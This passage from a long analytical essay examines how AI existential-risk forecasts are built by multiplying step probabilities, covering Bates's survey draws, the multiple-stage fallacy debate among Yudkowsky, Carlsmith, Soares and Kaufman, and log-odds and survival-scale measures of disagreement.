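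The 14 experts are also among the 42, so comparing the two groups understates the gap between experts and non-experts. If everyone answered every question, the other 28 people must have averaged about 46% on disempowerment and had a product of about 14%. Disempowerment then accounts for 64% of that gap, so the overlap hardly affects its share. The experts' higher total is only weak evidence of higher risk because, as Bates points out, people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it.

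The survey had other problems. Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant, and only some assumed that no other existential catastrophe would come first. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% because certainty has no finite odds. As a result, someone who answered 99.9% was recorded as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

### What the draws showed

Bates built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by drawing one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplying them. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average answers.

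Few individual answers were very low. Replying to a reader who asked about outliers, he counted five people who gave exactly one answer below 10%, two who gave two, two who gave three, and one who gave four. That makes 19 low answers, from 10 people who were 24% of the sample. Random drawing spreads those answers out, so at least 37% of the synthetic chains must contain one or more of them. The few sceptics who doubted several steps therefore affect a larger share of the chains than their share of the sample.

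Another reader suggested discarding the most extreme 10% of answers at each step. He tried it, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He said he had removed the lowest answers, but it is unclear whether he also removed the highest. After the cut, only disempowerment still had answers an order of magnitude apart. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked.

He anticipated the objection that a model with enough steps can produce any low number, so he tested a shorter chain. He merged disempowerment with catastrophe, because losing control of everything may itself be a catastrophe, and merged deployment with access to high-impact resources. With four steps, somewhat fewer draws had very low overall probabilities, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

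This check is weaker evidence than it seems, because the geometric mean could hardly have changed. He merged two steps by multiplying each person's answers to them, so the average logarithm of the merged step is the sum of the two steps' average logarithms. The geometric mean of the probabilities therefore stays the same however one groups the steps, and the geometric mean of the odds stays close to it when most totals are small. The check does show that a shorter chain still gives many low totals, because one low answer is enough to make a total low.

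Bates also admits that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI were a digital copy of a human brain, it would share human values. The same development would then bring about AGI and make alignment easy, so drawing the two answers separately would be wrong. He looked for a fix and concluded that the problem wasn't fatal but that solving it would take a better statistician. Sandberg and colleagues also treat their factors as uncorrelated, but they tested two kinds of correlation and found only modest effects.

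### The mean total does not fall

Even if the steps are independent, the draws do not show that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. When quantities vary independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. If the estimates for a step spread out but keep the same mean, the mean of the product doesn't change. The median and geometric mean usually fall, because very low values have so much influence on a log scale.

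Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each step has a mean of 50%, so the mean total is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, the same as if each step were known to be 50%. The geometric mean of each step is 30%, so the geometric mean of the total is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%.

| Number of steps at 10% | Share of combinations | Total probability | Contribution to the mean total |
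|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% | 0.83 points |
| 1 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.55 points |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.15 points |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 0.02 points |
| 4 or more | 34.4% | 0.008% or less | 0.002 points |

The median total is also 0.07%, and 89% of the combinations are below 1%. But more than half of the expected risk comes from the one combination in 64 where every step is at 90%. The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean grows with the number of steps, from 1.67 for one step to 21 for six.

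The survey data behave as this rule predicts. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 draws was 9.65%. A commenter pointed out that no simulation was needed to find it, because the arithmetic means of the six steps should multiply to the same number. When Bates calculated that product he got 9.74%, and he attributed the small difference to missing answers. In the discussion he supplied enough figures to compare several ways of averaging the same survey:

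| Calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Average the 5,000 random draws | 9.7% | 1.6% |

His headline comparison, 18.7% against 1.6%, uses the right-hand column in the first and last rows. That column depends heavily on whether one averages before or after multiplying, because the geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 91%. For totals of 50% and 1%, the two means are 25.5% and 9%. Most answers to the individual steps were high and most totals were low, so using the geometric mean of odds raised the averages for the steps and lowered the average for the totals. With arithmetic means in both rows, the estimate is 9.7% whether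 or not one allows for uncertainty.

Drawing each step's answer at random from the respondents, instead of multiplying each person's own answers, lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.7%. The mean falls because respondents who gave high answers on some steps tended to give high answers on others, and random drawing separates those answers.

Respondents also estimated the total directly, and the geometric mean of odds of their estimates was 23.2%. Bates took the closeness of this number to 18.7% as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But if each person's answers for the steps are multiplied together and the products are averaged in the same way, the result is 2.3%, a tenth of the direct estimate. Some of that gap may come from the few people who gave several low answers, whose products can be far smaller than any total they would write down.

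### Which average is the probability?

Several readers objected to using the geometric mean at all. About 5% of the draws had a risk of at least 50%. If the draws represent possible worlds, those draws alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the geometric mean of 1.6%.

One reader, who worked at the foundation behind the contest but not on the contest itself, used a bet to explain the problem with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose you gain $80 if you win the bet and lose $20 if you don't, and you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You would lose $19 on average if the chance is 1% and gain $29 if it is 49%. Overall, the bet is worth $5, which matches the result from using the arithmetic mean of the two chances, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, at which the bet seems to lose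 $11 on average, so you would turn down a good bet.

The comparison with alien life fails for the same reason. The Drake equation gives an expected number of civilisations, and the chance that there are none depends on the whole distribution of that number. In the toy example, uncertainty could therefore raise the chance of an empty galaxy from almost nothing to 21% without changing the mean. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability of one event. In another commenter's example, if that probability is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall probability is the average of the two, 18%.

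In his replies, the author said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and thought either mean could be defended. He cared more about the distribution, which he thought a single number hides. He gave the example of a house with roughly a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. It makes sense to sell or rewire the dangerous house but do almost nothing to the safe one, so it's worth finding out who did the wiring. He argued that funders should likewise prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds and spend more on learning which one they are in.

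This is a good argument for looking at distributions, and his critics mostly accepted it, but it doesn't lower the probability of a fire. It also depends on the assumption that the spread in the survey represents a fact we could discover, such as who did the wiring, and the answers don't establish that.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The survey measured how much people disagreed about each step, not how unsure each person was. One commenter imagined two respondents who would both put humanity's chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks there is an even chance that alignment is very easy, with 99% survival, or very hard, with 1% survival. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% for a step, the draws would have shown no uncertainty about it, however unsure each of them was. Bates had deliberately not asked for distributions,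 and some respondents complained that a single number couldn't express their view.

When people disagree, there is a case for pooling their forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. A supporter quoted in the discussion said that it had beaten both the mean of probabilities and the median in two large tests. Unlike the arithmetic mean of probabilities, it also gives the same answer whether the group pools its forecasts before or after learning a new fact, as long as everyone agrees how strong the fact is as evidence. Everyone's log-odds then change by the same amount, and so does their average.

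But the same supporter recommended the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another. In another commenter's example, one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10% probability, for a total of one in a million, and the other gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. If you think only one of them understands AI, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 47%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. Drawing each step's probability at random from the two forecasters gives a mean of 2.6%, because nearly every draw mixes their answers into a view that neither holds.

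The author replied that 0.4% was the better summary, since averaging would round the first forecaster's one in a million to something like 1%. That would seriously distort a description of what the two people think, but not an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, because a one-in-a-million estimate with an even chance of being wrong gives little reassurance.

The reader who posed the betting example suggested pooling people's answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, describing the remaining uncertainty with distributions, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the total probability. If the steps are independent and each step's distribution has the pooled answer as its mean, this gives 18.7% for the survey, which is the figure the essay set out to correct. I don't think that makes 18.7% right, because it depends on pooling step by step, but a defensible procedure can clearly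 give a result far from 1.6%.

### One model of catastrophe

All of these calculations take the list of steps as given. Other objections concerned structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model itself is set up correctly. One commenter argued that surveying people about a chain of steps that must all go wrong will produce a low number, and that the same survey about separate routes to disaster would produce a much higher one. He thought both would be biased. He thought it would be fairer to build several models, weight them by plausibility and average their results, though he wasn't enthusiastic about that either.

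The author agreed that structural uncertainty needed study but said it would take another essay. He had searched the forums for models that stated both the steps and their probabilities, and had found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews with new probabilities for its steps. He said people who believed in many routes to catastrophe should publish their own model. He also doubted that such a model would necessarily raise his estimate, because some of the added routes might make deliberate misuse easier, and misuse before loss of control would lower the risk of the particular catastrophe in the contest question.

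Bates did concede that two of his summary sentences were too broad, and changed them to refer only to out-of-control AGI. Another assumption he names in the essay could matter more. He assumes that the chain describes a single AGI, the one that comes closest to causing a catastrophe. He writes that the model greatly misdescribes the situation if containing one system doesn't mean that people will contain the next. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of disempowering humanity, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed.

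## The case that multiplying steps biases the estimate

Bates expected critics to say that a model with enough steps can produce any low number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists several stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these to get a low overall probability. Yudkowsky objects that anyone can do this to almost any claim, including claims that turn out to be true.

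### Silver's forecast and the parts of the fallacy

His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's values for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets then put it at 75%, and Trump won it.

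Yudkowsky allowed that a low number may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. He thought the mistake was in the later stages. A candidate who has already passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver believed, so his chances of passing the other two should be well above 50%. The market price fits something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Using those two values in Silver's chain raises the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.5%, which is nearly three times as high but still very low. One election can't show which number was better.

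Yudkowsky attributes such errors to three causes, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post defending the method. One is that forecasters don't condition the probability of each stage on success in the earlier ones. Even people who know they should do this can fail, because imagining that a candidate has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it.

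Suppose that a disaster requires three steps, and that each has a 90% chance if AI progress is sudden and a 20% chance if it is gradual. A forecaster considers sudden and gradual progress equally likely, so she gives the first step a 55% chance. If that step happens, sudden progress becomes more likely, which raises the probability of the second step to 77%. If both happen, the probability of the third rises to 87%. The correct product is 37%, but she would get 17% if she used 55% for every step.

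The estimate can also be biased because people avoid probabilities near 100%. Six steps at 90% multiply to only 53%, and getting a total of 90% from six steps requires an average above 98% per step. Readers who know that overconfidence is common may be especially reluctant to write such numbers. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

The remaining cause of bias is ignoring other routes to the outcome, which seems to be the smallest problem for Carlsmith's argument. He would have added a percentage point or two for other routes, which multiplies his total by 1.2 to 1.4. Lifland's steps multiply to 30%, and he put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, a similar increase. Others may believe in many more routes, but these adjustments are much smaller than the millionfold differences between reviewers.

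### Soares's review and Carlsmith's replies

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a product near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two numbers, 4.4%, and Soares worried that the figure mostly reflected the method.

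This coincidence is weak evidence. If Carlsmith's values had drifted towards 50%, his total should have risen from about 1.6% to 12.5% when he reduced the argument from six premises to three. He got about 5% both times, because his values averaged 61% over six premises and 36% over three (as geometric means). However, he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Soares also tested this on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower number, then quickly chose values to the nearest 5% (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%), which multiply to 69%. He thought even 77% was too low, partly because he expected his conditional probabilities to rise on reflection, and partly because there were other routes to catastrophe, such as someone unintentionally deploying a misaligned system that didn't look attractive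 to deploy.

So adding three steps lowered Soares's total by a factor of 1.1, but his three-premise total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Soares said that a gap this large implied real disagreement about AI, and he spent most of the review on it. For example, he expected AI systems to go quickly from being able to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warning it got, as he thought it was doing with the coronavirus pandemic.

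Carlsmith replied in the review. He was sympathetic to the argument about the narrow range of abilities, and said he had been considering changing his disempowerment step to reflect a stronger correlation with trillion-dollar failures. This is the kind of correction that follows from Yudkowsky's point about conditioning. If the step went from 40% to 80%, Carlsmith's total would double to about 10%.

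Carlsmith didn't accept that the argument had too many steps. In his view, each argument has a "true conjunctiveness" that a good breakdown should capture. The claim that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you combines several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to assess it. He thought the AI argument needed at least three claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it and die. He thought reasonable people could have largely separate doubts about each of these, and he felt the same about his own six premises.

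When several steps share a common cause, Carlsmith recommended making that cause a premise. For example, if Trump's chances at every stage depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one, and also account for the cases in which he wins without being one. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included a fast take-off (a rapid jump in AI abilities), general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things.

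He also doubted that his premises missed much of the risk. Almost any story of AI catastrophe includes more than a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, so requiring them excludes few scenarios. The most likely exceptions were cases where incentives were weak, or where alignment was easy but people still got it wrong, and he didn't think these made up close to half of the risk.

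Soares agreed that some arguments are truly conjunctive, but he considered Carlsmith's numbers far too low. He wanted to compare the chain of conditions needed for catastrophe with a chain of those needed for survival. He also thought Carlsmith's approach would overestimate the chance of survival unless the forecaster was skilled at assigning extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no sign of that skill in the report.

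### What this does to comparisons by ratio

A bias that multiplies two forecasters' values for a step by the same factor doesn't change the log ratio of those values. For example, if both forecasters give half the value they should, their totals are too low, but the step's share of the gap between the totals is still correct, provided the totals contain no other errors.

If people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, their published estimates can understate how much pessimists and sceptics disagree. Suppose that, for one premise, a pessimist who should write 99% writes 90%, and a sceptic who should write 0.1% writes 1%. The pessimist's total falls by a factor of 1.1 and the sceptic's rises by a factor of 10, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 11, mostly because of the sceptic's change.

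The choice of steps can also change which step looks most important. If two people differ by a factor of 100 on one step and 20 on another, their totals differ by a factor of 2,000, and the 100-fold step accounts for 61% of the gap on a log scale. If that step is split into two parts, each with a 10-fold difference, the total gap is unchanged, but each part accounts for only 30% of it, and the 20-fold step is now the largest at 39%.

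The same could happen with Kokotajlo and Thorstad. If alignment difficulty were split equally into two premises, its 46% share of their disagreement would become two shares of 23%. Disempowerment, at 36%, would then be the largest source of disagreement, even though neither man's views had changed.

Carlsmith and Soares each gave probabilities for both the six-step and the three-step version, so the effect appears in real estimates. This table matches steps to premises only approximately, because the shorter version has no separate premise about incentives.

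| Part of the argument | Shares of the gap with six steps | Shares with three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% | 9.5% |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 9% and 31% | 35% |
| High-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe | 15%, 33% and 2% | 55% |

With six steps, disempowerment accounts for the largest share of the gap, slightly more than alignment difficulty. With three premises, everything after the alignment problem is a single step, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Adding the six-step shares within each part of the argument gives 10%, 40% and 50%, which is close to the three-premise result but not identical, because each man's total also differs between the two versions. Sums over a whole part of the argument are therefore more reliable than a ranking of individual steps.

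A shared background belief is harder to deal with. In the example with sudden and gradual progress, a second forecaster might give sudden progress only a 10% chance and agree with the first about everything else.

| | First step | Second step, given the first | Third step, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress at 50% | 55% | 77% | 87% | 37% |
| Sudden progress at 10% | 27% | 43% | 68% | 8% |
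| Share of the log gap | 47% | 38% | 15% | 100% |

The log shares are arithmetically correct, but the table makes one disagreement, about how suddenly AI will progress, look like three. An analyst who wanted to bring these forecasters closer together might commission research on the first step, when it would be more useful to study how sudden progress will be. If we make sudden progress a premise and follow only that branch, the totals become 36% and 7%, and the new premise accounts for the whole difference. The branch with gradual progress adds less than one percentage point to either total.

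The reviewers' numbers fit this pattern. Among the nine with a usable number for every step, the rank correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is 0.95, where 1 would mean the reviewers fall in the same order on both steps. Among the 20 superforecasters who gave numbers for both steps, the correlation is only 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of that size. Open Philanthropy looked for critics on both sides, which probably made the reviewers' views look more consistent than those of a typical group.

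These correlations do not show that anyone failed to condition, because the two forecasters in the example both condition correctly and the second still gives lower values on every step. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith similarly saw little connection in the world between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is, but thought that one belief, such as trust in Yudkowsky's judgement, could affect a person's answers to both.

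### Defences of multiplying

The chain rule is exact, so two correct breakdowns of the same event must give the same probability, however many steps each contains. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore about how people choose the probability of each step. Yudkowsky recommended giving up the method, but it would be enough to do better at estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, if people can manage that.

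Kaufman thinks they can. He had used a chain of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work, that is, whether future technology could revive someone whose body or brain was frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He agreed that imagining such conditions is hard, and that this difficulty is a reason to trust the results less.

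He also considered other routes, such as repairing and reviving the frozen body itself. He gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the body from ice are toxic, so including it would hardly change his answer. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work, chose a threshold for signing up before he built the model, and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

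Kaufman admitted a mistake in how he used middling probabilities. The first version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He fixed this in a later version, though Yudkowsky still objected to that one. Kaufman suggests checking the parts against the whole. For example, giving 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China is consistent only if a war with either country would always be a war with both.

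Kaufman noted that two bad examples, Silver's and his own, are little evidence of how the method performs in general. He pointed to businesses that estimate what fraction of potential customers will get through each stage of a sale and then multiply the fractions, which he says works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can often measure each stage and correct its estimates. Nobody can do that for the disempowerment of humanity, so the comparison supports multiplying probabilities more than it supports anyone's numbers for AI.

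A more recent dispute concerns a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He estimated the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five stages:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods do not align them either | 30% |
| People do not shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
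| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

He knew about the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He also thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, whereas it is still far from certain that everyone dies if AI turns out to be misaligned and no warning comes. He added that people also make the opposite error, forgetting that a claim with many requirements is true only if all of them are met.

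Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that people can intend to condition and still commit the fallacy. He objected most to the blogger's use of the "outside view" on each step, a general allowance for uncertainty that ignores the details. Harms imagined someone who estimates the chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, and picks 99% for every year because it sounds reasonable. Multiplying these estimates implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Here the same habit makes the risk look high, because the probabilities being multiplied are chances of survival.

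The blogger gives ordinary training a 30% chance of failing, and the better methods a 30% chance of failing too. If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, which should make the better methods more likely to fail. Raising the second 30% to 60% would double his total to 5.2%. He may already have allowed for this, if he would otherwise have given the better methods more than a 70% chance of success, but his numbers don't show whether he did.

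Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue system among many aligned ones, gradual loss of human influence, and dangers nobody has thought of. The blogger did cover deliberate misuse, with a separate estimate of 8%.

However, long lists of routes can bias a total upward, as Soares acknowledged. If any one of n independent routes is enough and each has a 50% chance, the total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 98% for six routes. Ten independent routes at 5% each still give 40%, and someone reluctant to go below 5% can raise the total further by thinking of more routes. People also tend to describe overlapping routes as if they were separate. So anyone who adds routes to correct for the multiple-stage fallacy needs to be as careful with low probabilities as someone multiplying steps needs to be with high ones.

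### Products and direct estimates

If multiplication biases people downward, their products should be lower than the totals they would have given directly. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the last part of Good Judgment's survey of superforecasters described this suspected bias and asked whether each person's product differed significantly from a direct estimate, and in which direction.

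The totals that people entered are a further test. Seventeen superforecasters and nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave six values above zero and an exact total. For 20 of these 26 people, the total matches the product or comes close, allowing for rounding. The exceptions are:

| Person | Product of steps | Stated total | Stated total ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
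| Superforecaster AI Expert #9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Superforecaster AI Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Superforecaster AI Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Superforecaster AI Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Five of the six stated totals are higher than the product of the step probabilities, as Yudkowsky would expect. The entry for Expert #10 is doubtful because it averages two sets of answers, and the product of averaged probabilities can differ from the average of the two products.

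The 20 matches are weaker evidence against a bias than they look, because most of the 20 people probably multiplied their step probabilities and wrote down the result. One superforecaster gave a total of 0.000009%, which is unlikely to have come from intuition. The 12 superforecasters among the 20 had at least read a description of the objection, but people can read about a bias and still not correct for it.

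Experts #4 and #9 may have misread the later steps. Expert #4 gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three steps and 5% for the total. As conditional probabilities, those three values multiply to about 0.02%, far below the stated total. They make much more sense as overall probabilities that everything up to and including each step happens. Expert #9's last three values of 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, fit the same reading fairly well. If Expert #4 did mean overall probabilities, the conditional probability of disempowerment would be about 70% (5% divided by 7%), and a ratio comparison that used the 5% would greatly exaggerate the disagreement about that step.

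Group medians are a poor test of whether multiplying steps biases the estimate, because the median total can differ from the product of the median steps even if everyone multiplies correctly. The solo forecasts from September 2022 show how large this difference can be. For the 18 people who gave six numbers and an exact total, zeros included, the step medians multiply to 1.3%, but the median of their individual products is only 0.2% and the median of their stated totals is about 0.25%. Combining the medians produced a sixfold error by itself, in the opposite direction to the gap in May 2023, when the superforecasters' median total (1%) was five times the product of their median steps (0.2%).

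In May 2023, the same group answered a shorter version of the question. It gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, about 12 times the product of the six medians. If Yudkowsky is right, a shorter chain should give a higher estimate. But the shorter question also allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and both products come from multiplying medians.

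Bates's survey doesn't settle whether multiplying steps biases the estimate either. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, which is close to the product of the average answers (18.7%), but ten times the result of multiplying each person's answers and then averaging those products.

### Experiments on compound events

A direct estimate above the product doesn't show that the product is wrong, because people also misjudge compound events when they consider them as a whole. Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red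 in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning.

These people overestimated the chance that a series of likely steps would all happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely alternatives would. The same tendency could make a direct estimate of AI risk too high if every step seems likely, as every step did to Kokotajlo, and too low if the risk comes from many unlikely routes. However, the marble bets had known probabilities. Someone forecasting AI has to choose the probabilities as well as combine them, and the multiple-stage fallacy is mostly about how people choose them.

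Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied the effect of describing an event in more detail, which they called unpacking. When they asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. Other participants estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Mentioning specific causes seems to have made the whole category look more likely.

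Kaufman's first cryonics model had the same weakness, since it listed many ways to fail. Each step in a chain like Carlsmith's prompts the forecaster to think of reasons it might not happen, which could lower the final estimate, while a list of separate routes to catastrophe prompts reasons it might happen. A forecaster can check for this by merging two neighbouring steps and estimating them as one. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, could ask whether 9% is the right probability that every attempt at alignment fails, given that people build superintelligent agents.

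## The case for measuring survival as well as catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 99%. Their estimates differ by a factor of only 1.1 on the scale used so far, but the chances of survival they give humanity, 10% and 1%, differ by a factor of ten.

On a log scale, sceptics' estimates can be very far apart, but pessimists' estimates crowd together just below 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects some public estimates, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Those two estimates differ by a factor of 5, less than the factor of 8 between Kokotajlo's product and Carlsmith's. The corresponding survival probabilities, 0.01% and 80%, differ by a factor of 8,000. Some of that difference may arise because people use "doom" for anything from human extinction to a loss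 of control over society.

### Where a pessimist's hope comes from

If an AI catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 99% probability, the probability of catastrophe is 94.1% and the probability of survival is 5.9%. Lowering one step to 90% reduces the probability of catastrophe to 85.6%, a factor of 1.1, and raises the probability of survival to 14.4%, a factor of about 2.5.

Survival also has an exact breakdown. For the catastrophe not to happen, either step 1 fails, or step 1 holds and step 2 fails, and so on down the chain. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up:

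1 − P = (1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + …

When every step is close to certain, each term is close to 1 − pᵢ, so the least certain step contributes the most to the probability of survival. In the example, the 90% step contributes between 9.5 and 10 of the 14.4 percentage points of survival, depending on its place in the chain. That is more than the other five steps contribute together, yet making the step certain would raise the catastrophe estimate by only 11% in relative terms.

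The same calculation for three of the people in Carlsmith's review process gives the following, in percentage points:

| First step to fail | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Incentives | 13.0 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 31.2 | 17.3 | 8.5 |
| High-impact failures | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Disempowerment | 8.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
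| No catastrophe by this route | 94.9 | 56.5 | 31.0 |

Almost half of the probability of survival in Soares's six-step version comes from the possibility that nobody can build APS systems affordably by 2070. If he became certain that somebody could, his probability of catastrophe would rise by a factor of 1.2, from 69% to 81%, while his probability of survival would fall by a factor of 1.6, from 31% to 19%.

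The rows depend on the order of the steps, because a future in which two steps would have failed counts only under the earlier one. The table therefore shows how each person expects catastrophe to be avoided, but it is a poor measure of how much two people disagree about a step.

### The elasticity of survival

Let S be the survival probability, 1 − P. Raising a step's probability pᵢ by a small amount raises P at the rate P/pᵢ, so it lowers S at the same rate. Multiplying by pᵢ/S turns this into a proportional change:

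elasticity of survival with respect to step i = −(P/pᵢ) × (pᵢ/S) = −P/(1 − P)

The elasticity of survival with respect to any step is the odds of catastrophe with a minus sign. Like the elasticity of catastrophe, which is 1, it is the same for every step, but it depends on the total probability of catastrophe. At Carlsmith's total of 5.1%, it is about −0.05, so raising any step by 1% of its value lowers survival by about 0.05%. At a total of 50%, it is −1. At 95%, it is −19, so lowering any step by 1% of its value raises survival by 19%, from 5% to 5.95%.

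The formula is also exact for large changes if each percentage change is measured from the starting value. If the probability of catastrophe is 95% and the probability of one step halves, the probability of survival rises by 19 × 50%, or 950%, from 5% to 52.5%.

So the survival scale makes every step more elastic for pessimists and less elastic for sceptics, but it doesn't make one step more elastic than another.

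### Using the log-odds of the total

Neither scale works at both ends, but the log-odds of the total does. Since

ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln P − ln(1 − P)

the ratio between two people's odds is the ratio of their catastrophe probabilities multiplied by the ratio of their survival probabilities, with the larger number on top each time. Three pairs of estimates, each 9 points apart, show how the scales differ:

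| Pair of totals | Catastrophe ratio | Survival ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 45.5% and 54.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 90% and 99% | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |

Multiplying Soares's three premises gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, and multiplying Kokotajlo's six steps gives 43.5%. Soares's chance of catastrophe is 1.8 times Kokotajlo's, while Kokotajlo's chance of survival is 2.4 times Soares's. Their odds of catastrophe therefore differ by a factor of 4.3, which is a fairer measure of how far apart the two estimates are than 1.8.

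The elasticity of the odds with respect to a step is 1 + P/(1 − P), which simplifies to 1/(1 − P). For Carlsmith it is 1.05, hardly different from the elasticity of his total. At 95% it is 20. If we measure the change in the step by its log-odds as well, as a way of comparing equally strong pieces of evidence, the sensitivity becomes

change in the log-odds of the total per unit of step log-odds = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − P)

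In the chain with five steps at 99% and one at 90%, this sensitivity is 0.69 for the 90% step and 0.07 for each of the others. On the catastrophe scale, the sensitivities are 0.10 and 0.01. Dividing the catastrophe sensitivities by 1 − P scales them all equally, so the steps keep the same ranking, with the least certain first.

On the log-odds scale, the effects of individual steps no longer add up exactly to the total gap between two estimates, a problem that percentage points also had. Suppose one pessimist gives all six steps 99%, for a total of 94.1%, and another gives two steps 90% and the rest 99%, for a total of 77.8%. Their odds differ by a factor of 4.6. Starting from the first estimate, lowering just one of the disputed steps to 90% changes the odds by a factor of 2.7, which is 65% of the gap on the log scale, so the two separate effects add up to 131%. Lowering them one after the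 other attributes 65% of the gap to whichever step is changed first and 35% to the other, although the two disagreements are identical.

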